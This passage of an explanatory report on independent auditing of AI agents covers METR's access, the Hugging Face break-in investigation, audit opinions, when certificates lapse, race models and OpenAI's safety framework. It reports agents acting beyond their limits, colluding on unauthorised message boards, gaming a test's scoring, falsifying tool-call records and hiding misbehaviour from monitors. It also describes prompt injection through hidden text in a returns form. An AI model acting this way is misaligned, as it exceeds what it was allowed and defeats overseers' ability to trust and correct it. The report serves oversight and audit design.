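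| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and alignment tests for six weeks | No public results about internal-only models |

### METR's proposal to look beyond recorded misbehaviour

METR has proposed an alignment assessment that includes a broad survey of misbehaviour by a developer's models. OpenAI has so far agreed to something narrower, as it acknowledges in the announcement that thezvi quotes. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, sample saved versions of the model, read training and testing records, and run experiments to provoke bad behaviour. Its task includes looking for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

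That search is essential because a developer's own records may greatly understate the problem. Suppose monitors flag 200 of a million agent runs. Reading all 200 would show evaluators only what the monitors caught. If the evaluators also read 3,000 unflagged runs chosen at random and found misbehaviour in three, they would estimate that the monitors had missed about 1,000 cases, five times the number flagged. The estimate would be rough, with a 95% range from about 200 to 2,900, but it would show that the original count was a poor measure of risk.

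Reading at random is a poor way to find very rare failures, so METR also needs to run experiments. Agents may also hide evidence. In October, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up misbehaviour, and recommended that companies protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other security-critical systems.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Assessing several companies in the same exercise lets readers compare them, as long as each company provides similar material.

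### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research then investigated what the agents had done and why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the limits of their work in unusual detail.

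The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about its data. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or use the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

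On the first two visits, the reviewers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI, the company under investigation, had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually reviewed.

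To check whether the larger set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts were incomplete, so they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of what those agents did there.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) refers to "thousands" of agents collaborating, a higher figure than the investigators', so it is worth reading their own report. The agents seem to have been trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that nobody could complete by the permitted route. The test's creators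 estimate that this was true of 30–40% of its targets. They had not intended this, and it isn't always easy to tell whether a weakness can be exploited.

The investigators were less sure that the records were accurate. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some tool calls, so the record showed one command when another had run. The cases they found were small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out larger falsifications, because the most successful ones might have left no trace.

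Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators also relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. It overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and often accepted an attacking agent's account of events. The investigators caught some of these errors and expect that others remain. They saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

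OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the causes in training or the planned remedies. METR had outlined a fuller inquiry in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that this inquiry would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR thought this could take weeks or months. Without such an inquiry, the public knows a good deal about the attack but much less about whether it could happen again.

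OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, apart from redactions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their findings. An investigator with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry about this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

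The attack was one of several agent incidents in 2026. AISI's agents had also acted outside a test's limits, as described earlier. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been making unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI reported that agents compromised more of its systems after the period investigated. In September, METR's president testified to a US Senate subcommittee about patterns across the industry (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

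The retailer would have far less influence than METR after a serious failure. Its contract should require the vendor to preserve all records as soon as an incident is discovered, identify the exact model version, and request the developer's records for the affected conversations.

### The dispute over access

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. CNA reports that AI companies also fear that evaluators' staff could take secrets to rivals. Sharing information with evaluators does carry a security risk, because attackers target them too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

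Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, prospective buyers, penetration testers and product-testing laboratories. A developer can let a few auditors read the most sensitive documents on its premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. OpenAI took similar precautions when evaluators tested its monitoring system. The evaluators had escorts and used computers that never left the building, and they still found serious weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI systems summarise material that is too sensitive to share, but the errors in the Hugging Face analysis are a reason to use that method sparingly.

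Confidentiality is harder to reconcile with publication. METR recently studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that Anthropic's redactions included some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk. Readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing that evidence. This may be acceptable if METR can say what kind of evidence is missing and how it affected the conclusions. A redaction that the evaluator can't mention is much worse, because readers will assume they have the whole argument.

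Access also takes money and staff time. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in six days and took up researchers' time during a crisis. But one audit of a developer can serve every company that builds on its models. If a thorough audit cost $2 million and the developer had 10,000 business customers, that would be $200 per customer, the same as the retailer's limit for a single refund.

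Developers have good reasons to control where auditors work and what they copy, but these reasons don't justify keeping auditors away from whole subjects, such as whether a company follows its own safety rules, or making them bargain for each improvement in access. thezvi quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who saw outside auditors negotiating over small increases in access after Altman had already promised them access close to an employee's.

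## Reporting the result and keeping it valid as the agent changes

Most people who rely on an audit see only the report, often just a summary of it, and the agent may have changed since the auditor signed the report. The wording should make clear which agent the auditor examined, what the auditor concluded, and which later changes would make that conclusion unsafe to rely on.

### What a usable report contains

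Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to state its scope and exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The table applies this list to the refund agent and adds the items that matter most once the agent changes.

| Item | Too vague to rely on | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Version and scope | "The vendor's support agent" | Support Agent 4.1 with the model version of 14 June, the retailer's instructions, order lookup, refunds and email; excludes the fraud-scoring service |
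| Criteria | "Industry best practice" | At most $200 per order, paid only to the customer who placed it; no customer sees another's order |
| Period | "2026" | Refunds from 1 July to 31 December; adversarial tests from 1 to 12 December |
| Tests and exceptions | "Extensive testing, no critical findings" | No wrong refund in 3,000 different conversations; attackers obtained an improper refund in 2 of 40 scenarios |
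| Level of assurance | "Independently verified" | Reasonable for refund totals, limited for disclosure of customer data |
| Assumptions | None given | The payment ledger is complete, and the developer does not change the model under the same name |
| End of validity | "Valid for 12 months" | A new model, a new tool, a higher refund limit or a serious incident, and in any case 12 months |

The last row is the one most often reduced to a date. A date is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether the agent has changed since the audit, and an agent can change completely in a week and then stay the same for a year.

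Many buyers will see only a summary. Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish one if the auditor attests that it is fair. Without that attestation, a buyer should treat the summary as the vendor's own account.

### Clean, qualified and withheld opinions

Accountants have standard forms of conclusion, and each would read differently for the refund agent:

- Unqualified, or clean: "Refunds by Support Agent 4.1 from July to December met the criteria in all material respects."
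- Qualified: "Except for 41 orders in November on which repeated refunds exceeded $200 in total, refunds by the agent met the criteria in all material respects."
- Refusal to conclude, which accountants call a disclaimer of opinion: "We express no opinion on the agent's refunds, because the vendor could not supply the refund service's log for October to December."

There is also an adverse opinion, in which the auditor concludes that the refunds did not meet the criteria.

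A qualified opinion can be more useful to a buyer than a clean one, because it identifies a fault that somebody can fix. The cause of the 41 overpaid orders matters more than their number. If they all date from the week after an engineer edited the refund service, the retailer should ask who approved that edit. If they are spread across the month, customers may have discovered that they can split a claim.

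An auditor's refusal to conclude leaves the buyer with no more assurance than before the audit. It doesn't mean that the agent failed, as vendors will stress. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A buyer can apply the same rule and treat the refund agent as unaudited until the log turns up.

### How a result goes out of date

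An old test result usually remains true. It just stops being about the agent in use. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates these two properties. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *Xₜ*)

where *Xₜ* is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. December's 3,000 conversations will always be valid evidence about the model that held them. They stop being applicable when the vendor replaces that model.

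Putting a more capable model into an existing agent can lower the agent's performance. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on agent software for research groups, cites results from AstaBench, a benchmark for research agents. After such a change, a general-purpose agent improved modestly, but several specialised agents scored lower than before, apparently because the software around them suited the old model. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that an operator's ordinary change procedures won't register a developer's release, because the release is not a change inside the operator's organisation.

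A new tool gives the agent new material to read. If the retailer adds parcel tracking, text from couriers' websites reaches the model, and an attacker could hide instructions there. A changed instruction such as "be generous to loyal customers" may alter thousands of decisions without any change to the code. Wider permissions make the agent's existing errors more harmful. New kinds of users make requests that nobody tested, such as a business customer returning 12 items from a 50-item order.

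The refund agent can also become less safe if nobody changes it. If someone publishes an attack in May that works on the agent, the results of December's adversarial tests are out of date from that day.

### What each change requires

The US government already has rules for sorting changes of this kind to the cloud services it uses. Under the *Significant Change Notification* rules of FedRAMP, its programme for assessing those services, a provider must classify each significant change as routine, adaptive or transformative. The exception is a change to the service's certification class, which requires a new assessment. In a preview version of the rules, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, routine changes need no formal notice. Under that version, providers report adaptive changes, which adjust existing components, within ten business days of finishing them, and should engage an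 outside assessor for transformative changes.

FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that providers can now notify the government of changes instead of asking permission first. That removes an obstacle to improving a service, but notice after a change suits agents poorly, because the refund agent would handle about 93,000 conversations in ten business days.

Agents have no agreed equivalent. Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has settled what size of change should trigger recertification. The following table is therefore a suggestion for the refund agent. A partial retest covers the findings that the change could affect, plus a fixed set of core cases. A full retest repeats everything, including the adversarial tests. During a suspension, nobody relies on the affected finding and the agent loses the affected function until a retest succeeds.

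| Change | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance only | New logo in the chat window | No action beyond recording it |
| Changed instruction | Returns accepted for 60 days instead of 30 | Partial retest of refund decisions |
| New tool that only reads | Parcel tracking | Partial retest with hostile text in the new source |
| New tool that acts | Changing delivery addresses | Full retest before release |
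| Wider permission | Refund limit raised to $500 | Partial retest before the new limit applies |
| New kind of user | Business customers | Partial retest with their orders and requests |
| New model, announced | The developer retires the old version | Full retest before release |
| New model, unannounced | The developer changes the model under the same name | Suspension until a full retest |
| Newly published attack | Instructions hidden in a returns form | Partial retest at once; suspension if the attack works |
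| Serious incident or false evidence | The agent reveals a customer's order | Suspension |

The fixed test set should contain the main tasks and every earlier failure. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running such a set automatically after any change to the model, the instructions or the documents the system reads. The tester looks for rule violations, such as a newly leaked address, and ignores differences in wording.

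Some researchers want stricter rules. *Recursive Governance* would suspend an agent immediately whenever its model version changes and allow no waiver for agents in its top two risk tiers. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) would void a certificate after any change to the agent's code or model version. These rules are hard to evade, but under the second, a vendor would lose its certificate for correcting a spelling mistake in its code, and buyers would soon ignore lapsed certificates. Suspension also seems unnecessary when the vendor can test the new model while the old one is still running.

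The weakness of a graded table is that the vendor classifying each change has an obvious reason to call it minor. The auditor should therefore write the table before issuing the certificate. The vendor should log every change, and the auditor should later examine a sample of those the vendor classed as needing no action.

### The refund agent's year

Suppose an audit firm certifies the retailer's agent in January for 12 months, based on the usable report above, with adversarial tests every quarter. The retailer is the buyer, and its insurer relies on the same documents.

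In January the retailer may rely on every finding, within its stated limits. The 3,000 clean conversations support the 0.1% upper bound on wrong refunds calculated earlier, and the two successful attacks show where to add a check.

On 10 March the developer retires the model, and the vendor moves to its successor the same day without a retest. The next quarterly tests are due on 9 April, a month and 200,000 conversations later. Until then the retailer can still rely on the $200 limit, because the refund service enforces it in ordinary code that hasn't changed, and on the findings about who can alter that code. It should no longer rely on the 0.1% bound, the attack results or any other finding that depended on the old model's judgement. It would be sensible for staff to approve refunds until April.

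The April tests have to be large enough to show whether the agent got worse. If the old version wrongly refused 2% of valid claims and the new one refuses 4%, a tester would need about 900 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 100 each, the likely result is around two refusals against four, which could easily be luck. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for checking whether an agent has deteriorated after a change, allows an "inconclusive" verdict for such cases, which a report limited to pass or fail would probably record as a pass.

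The new model does well in testing in April. In June the retailer raises the refund limit to $500. The vendor has changed nothing, so its records may not show the new limit. The retailer may still rely on April's results for privacy and for claims up to $200. The finding about the limit no longer applies because the criterion has changed. Someone needs to test a $501 refund and two $300 refunds on one order.

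The error rate doesn't carry over to larger claims either. Staff used to handle those, so the agent has never been tested on claims for broken laptops, only on claims for things like shoes and kettles. Even if the rate stayed at 0.1%, 200 wrong refunds a month at the new limit would cost $100,000, compared with $40,000 at the old one.

In September the agent reads hidden text in a returns form and emails one customer's order history to a stranger. The retailer switches off the email tool and preserves the records. It may still rely on the refund limit if it retested that limit in June and the ledger shows no overpayments. January's opinion on the previous July to December also remains valid as a record of that period. But the retailer can't rely on any finding about privacy or hidden instructions, including those from July's quarterly tests, until someone has found the cause and tested the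 agent against similar attacks.

The certifier must now decide whether to suspend the certificate. Bodies that certify management systems have procedures for this. TUV USA's *Certification Reduction of Scope Suspension or Withdrawal* (2016) provides for action when a client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements. TÜV NORD's *Suspension, Withdrawal and Changes on Certification* bars anyone who carried out the audits from deciding on suspension. This is a good rule because an auditor may be reluctant to admit that the original work missed something.

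A second retailer considering the same product in October could still receive a copy of the January certificate, which would not expire for another three months. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes publishing suspensions in a tamper-evident log that operators, insurers and regulators can read. A simple web page kept by the certifier would provide most of the same benefit.

### Proposals for continuous assurance

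The refund agent ran for a month of that year on a model nobody had tested. Several proposals from 2026 aim to shorten such gaps. Brundage and colleagues propose checking each thing as often as its rate of change requires. Governance would be reviewed once or twice a year, with an extra review after a release or an incident, and settings and behaviour would be monitored automatically. A certificate would be downgraded automatically when one of its assumptions failed.

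Staff in the legal department of a large aerospace company had built an agent for sensitive work, but nobody could explain how they would find out if it stopped working properly. Levy and Berger's solution, published in July, is a "readiness contract", a list of conditions to check regularly. For an agent that extracts information from documents, the conditions include whether it can reach its sources, whether its tools return the expected fields and whether it still has a named owner.

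Their prototype auditor is a customised version of ChatGPT that compares evidence about an agent with such a list. In the six scenarios mentioned earlier, its findings all matched those the researchers had set in advance, which were four confirmed faults and two matters it could not verify. But it runs continuously only if someone connects it to a scheduler, and the researchers did not measure how often it misses faults or raises false alarms.

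Lupo and colleagues tested the step after detection, in which software determines what the old evidence still supports. Their system gives one of four results: pass, pass with exceptions, fail or inconclusive. A good average score can't outweigh a failure on a mandatory item. They collected 80 runs of a bug-finding tool, 40 with each of two models. When they applied a stricter policy to the same evidence, the result changed from "pass with exceptions" to "fail" in about a thousandth of a second. Their test of 1,000 settings used copies of a single set of evidence, so it doesn't show that the system could handle 1,000 different situations.

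Shajari goes further by reducing what the agent may do when evidence is lost. In a simulated trading system, an agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 while the market resembled the one in its tests. When the market changed, the software withdrew live trading and let the agent only propose practice orders of up to $1,000. It restored the agent's powers when conditions returned to normal, and a change to a dashboard's colours had no effect. The software also rejected an order it had approved before withdrawing live trading. The refund agent could likewise act on an outdated approval if a supervisor approves a payment on Friday, the retailer lowers the limit on Saturday and the payment goes out on Monday.

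This is the most attractive of the three designs because it protects customers without waiting for anyone to read a report, but it has barely been tested. Shajari ran 48 scenario tests against a simulated broker, and none of these researchers tried their system on an agent with real customers. The software also responds only to the connections somebody has listed. If nobody had recorded that the refund findings depend on the model, the software would not respond when the model was replaced.

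Tests also have to stay valid when the business changes. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes test cases that look up the right answer in the live system each time they run, so a new price doesn't invalidate them. The study used them across 24 combinations of models, software and tasks, but did not test the effect of controlled changes to the tools themselves.

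### The case against constant monitoring

Levy and Berger concede that frequent checks increase cost, delay and noise. Of these, the cost of running tests is the easiest to address. *AgentAssay* reports 7,605 trials for $227, or about 3 cents each. At that price, 3,000 test conversations would cost about $90, and running them every day for a year would cost about $33,000. Stopping each test once the result was clear reduced the number of trials by 78%. Support conversations may be longer and more expensive than those trials, and people still have to investigate the failures, but the retailer could afford to run the full set after every change.

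False alarms are a more serious problem. If the retailer tests ten measures every day and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, it can expect about 180 false alarms a year from an agent that hasn't changed. Staff would soon stop reading them. Requiring two alarms in a row on fresh test cases would cut the number to about nine, but it would also delay the response to a real problem by a day, or about 6,700 conversations. That delay is acceptable for a small rise in wrongly refused claims, but not for a payment above the limit. The ledger records such payments directly, so staff can act on a single entry.

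A vendor that knows the daily test cases may also add instructions that handle exactly those cases, so that scores rise while customers notice no difference. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material. They also suggest planting marker text that would later reveal whether a model had trained on it. Such a promise is hard to enforce when the vendor's own servers process every test message. The retailer can protect itself better by sending new test requests through its ordinary chat window, mixed in with real ones. It can also monitor the outcomes it cares about, such as wrong refunds in the payment ledger, because a vendor that tunes its agent until none appear has fixed the problem.

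A subtler risk is that buyers accept monitoring in place of a result. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a critique of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, proposes replacing certificates issued on a single date with a "live subscription", under which an AI agent keeps attacking the product and prompting repairs. The argument that dated certificates lapse quickly is sound, although the paper's chart of the growing gap is schematic and not based on measurements. But from a certificate of enrolment, the retailer would learn only that somebody is testing the product, and would still need to know what they found.

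The retailer should compare the ledger and the refund agent's settings with the report every day, since a short program can do both. The retailer should also run the fixed test cases after each change, and have specialists do adversarial testing every quarter and whenever the model changes.

### Questions to ask on receiving a report

Zeltser advises buyers in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* to ask for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A buyer should ask for that and a few other things:

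1. Do the model, tools, instructions and limits in the report match those in use today?
2. What has changed since the period ended, and who decided whether each change needed a retest?
3. Is the opinion clean, qualified or withheld, and do any exceptions concern money or customer data?
4. What did the auditor ask to see and not receive?
5. Which findings depend on the model's judgement, and which on code that would survive a change of model?
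6. When did someone last attack the agent, and did they use methods published since the report?
7. Who must tell the buyer about a new model or an incident, and within how many days?
8. Who can suspend the certificate, and where would the buyer see that they had done so?

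## Deciding when to release under commercial pressure

By the time a buyer reads a report on the refund agent, somebody has already decided to release that version. The people who decide usually lose money while they wait. Careless releases are still avoidable, and OpenAI, for example, held back a new model in 2026. But commercial pressure can weaken the work behind a release in ways that a buyer won't see in the final report.

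### How pressure weakens safety work

Lost testing time is the easiest effect to measure. Suppose the vendor plans to run 3,000 test conversations over four weeks, but a rival's launch cuts the schedule to one week and 750 conversations. Either set could end without a wrong refund, and the vendor's sales team could then truthfully claim "no wrong refunds in testing." But by the earlier calculation, the shorter test raises the upper bound on the wrong-refund rate from 0.1% to 0.4%, and the retailer's possible monthly loss from $40,000 to $160,000.

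A team with a fixed launch date may also repeat a failed test until the agent passes. If an agent makes one wrong refund in every 1,000 conversations, it has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 test conversations without a wrong refund. If the team runs the whole set ten times and reports only the best run, the chance of a clean result rises to about 40%, although the agent is no better.

Documentation gets delayed because the software can ship without it. If the vendor lists the agent's known faults two weeks after launch, the retailer will have already configured the agent without that list.

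Teams may also relax their pass marks. A team that planned to allow 2% of valid claims to be wrongly refused may measure 3% and decide that is acceptable. The decision could be right, since the 2% may have been a guess. But an outsider can't tell whether the change was justified unless the team recorded the original figure and its reason for changing it.

A company is more likely to release an agent too early when its mistakes mostly harm other people. A retailer has good reason to test its agent for wrong refunds because it loses the money. If the agent reveals customers' addresses, much of the harm falls on the customers, who have no say in the launch date.

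### A model of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a mathematical model to explain why developers might cut precautions they value. They had in mind a race to build the first transformative AI, but they think the model could apply to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

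Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill matters much more than any lead a team can gain by cutting precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to that team than letting a rival win, so the cut gains it *εse*/*μ*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

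*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose *s* = 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams each choose *s* = 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%, even though every team would have preferred to avoid a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

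| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Competing teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leading team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions to stay ahead.

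Extra rivals usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

### How well the model fits companies that sell agents

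These percentages follow from the numbers put into the formulas, so they aren't forecasts. The model's usefulness here depends on how closely a vendor's position resembles a team's.

Dozens of vendors can sell support agents at once, so one that launches a month late may lose a few contracts but not the whole market. That should make the pressure to release weaker than in the model.

However, the model overstates a team's incentive to be careful because it assumes that a team that causes a disaster suffers as much as everyone else. A vendor whose agent leaks addresses might lose one client, while thousands of strangers deal with the fraud that follows.

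The model also treats precautions only as a delay. A refund limit enforced in code takes time to build, but it makes the agent easier to sell because a buyer can check it in an afternoon. The model better fits the decision about how long to look for leaks, because a buyer can't easily check whether the vendor spent four weeks or one.

The result about information is not a good argument against publishing audits. The teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are. That is closer to what a company learns from benchmark scores than from an audit report, which describes a rival's safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than the race would otherwise allow, and audits could help them check that everyone was keeping to the agreement.

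### Lenient garages in New York

There is good evidence that competition has weakened safety checks in another industry. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied the private garages that New York State licenses to test vehicle emissions. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, and a satisfied owner may bring in thousands of dollars of repair work a year.

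The researchers analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.07 percentage points in a garage's pass rate. Since only 7% of cars failed, this means that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed. The effect was 0.09 points after the researchers controlled for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood.

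Crowded areas might have higher pass rates for innocent reasons, or because neighbouring mechanics learn tricks from one another. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked for places where competition should make no difference:

- **Fleet garages.** 442 garages tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.
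- **Newer cars.** A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes before a test, but this leaves some of the car's self-checks incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on later cars, which made cheating harder. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for the older cars and hardly at all for the newer ones.

Garages in their first year of testing reacted about four times as strongly to each competitor as established garages did. Most new garages closed within two years, so they badly needed customers.

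In 2010 New York State carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover inspections of garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Even so, garages facing more competition were more lenient.

Audit firms most closely resemble garages that test car emissions, because a vendor paying for a certificate wants a pass much as a car owner does. Vendors are less like garages, since a car owner can ignore exhaust that other people breathe, but a retailer doesn't want an agent that overpays. Vendors competing for the retailer's business should therefore be careful with its money, though they have less reason to protect its customers' data unless the retailer insists on it. These conclusions are inferred from how garages behave, and software companies may behave differently.

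### Evidence that competition improves conduct

Other research suggests the opposite. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarises a study by four finance researchers, who found less misconduct at companies facing stronger competitive threats. To check that competition was the cause, they looked at industries where large tariff cuts had suddenly brought in foreign rivals, and found that misconduct fell there too. Companies facing more competition also tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries.

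The researchers think competition disciplines lazy managers. Competition mattered most where managers had the strongest incentives to neglect their duties, and it seemed to substitute for good internal governance. Companies that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterward, but the effect was significant only where they faced competitive pressure, presumably because customers could go elsewhere.

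The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because customers can punish misconduct only if they find out about it and dislike it. The garages' customers knew about the leniency and wanted it. The way researchers measure misconduct also matters. A count of known offences omits undetected ones, whereas Bennett and colleagues could infer cheating from the pass rates.

Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that a market with many small firms need not be prone to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional reaction. A vendor that specialises in agents for pharmacies may worry less about losing a sale to a careless general-purpose rival.

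Competition could therefore push an agent vendor in either direction. Customers have some influence over which, because a vendor gains little from careful work that they never ask to see.

### OpenAI's testing time

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who called the new schedule reckless. All three articles repeat the Financial Times report, so they don't corroborate one another.

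A few days later, OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it has built automated tests to keep up. Experts still carry out slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

A small update to a familiar model does need less new testing than GPT-4 did, and a test set that took months to write may take only hours to run. But automated tests mostly repeat known attacks, and the US government study described earlier showed how much more testers can find when they have time to develop new ones. A few days may be enough to run the automated tests but far too short to develop new attacks.

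### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a high-risk system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done so. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

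The clause makes sense in some cases. If criminals can already get the same dangerous help from an unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent little harm and may inconvenience legitimate users. The public acknowledgement also means outsiders should learn when OpenAI uses the clause, which is better than a quiet change.

However, the least careful company ends up setting the minimum standard. Suppose two developers have this clause and rate their safeguards at 8 out of 10. If a third releases a similar model with safeguards rated 3, both could drop to 4 and still meet the condition that they be more protective. The remaining limit would be how honestly each developer judged the effect on overall risk, and each could plausibly conclude that its contribution was small.

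The argument is also much stronger for misuse than for an agent's own mistakes. A criminal who can't use one model can switch to another, but a customer whose address has leaked is harmed just as much if a rival's agent leaks addresses too. A vendor of support agents would therefore have no good reason to copy the clause.

Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends whether to release a model. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation, with oversight from a board committee. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far more than the refund agent could cause.

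The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would deal with the problem through usage rules and investigations of misuse. A company can reasonably reorganise its rules this way, but a reader who checks only the framework would miss any protection that had moved elsewhere.

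The framework's 2025 version had no detailed safeguards for models at the "Critical" level, the highest risk level, and required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

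The old rule was plainly incomplete, though rewriting a rule just as it starts to apply looks bad. The new monitoring also added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. An outsider would still want to compare dated versions of the rules with dated test results, to check that OpenAI had not fitted the requirements to the model.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

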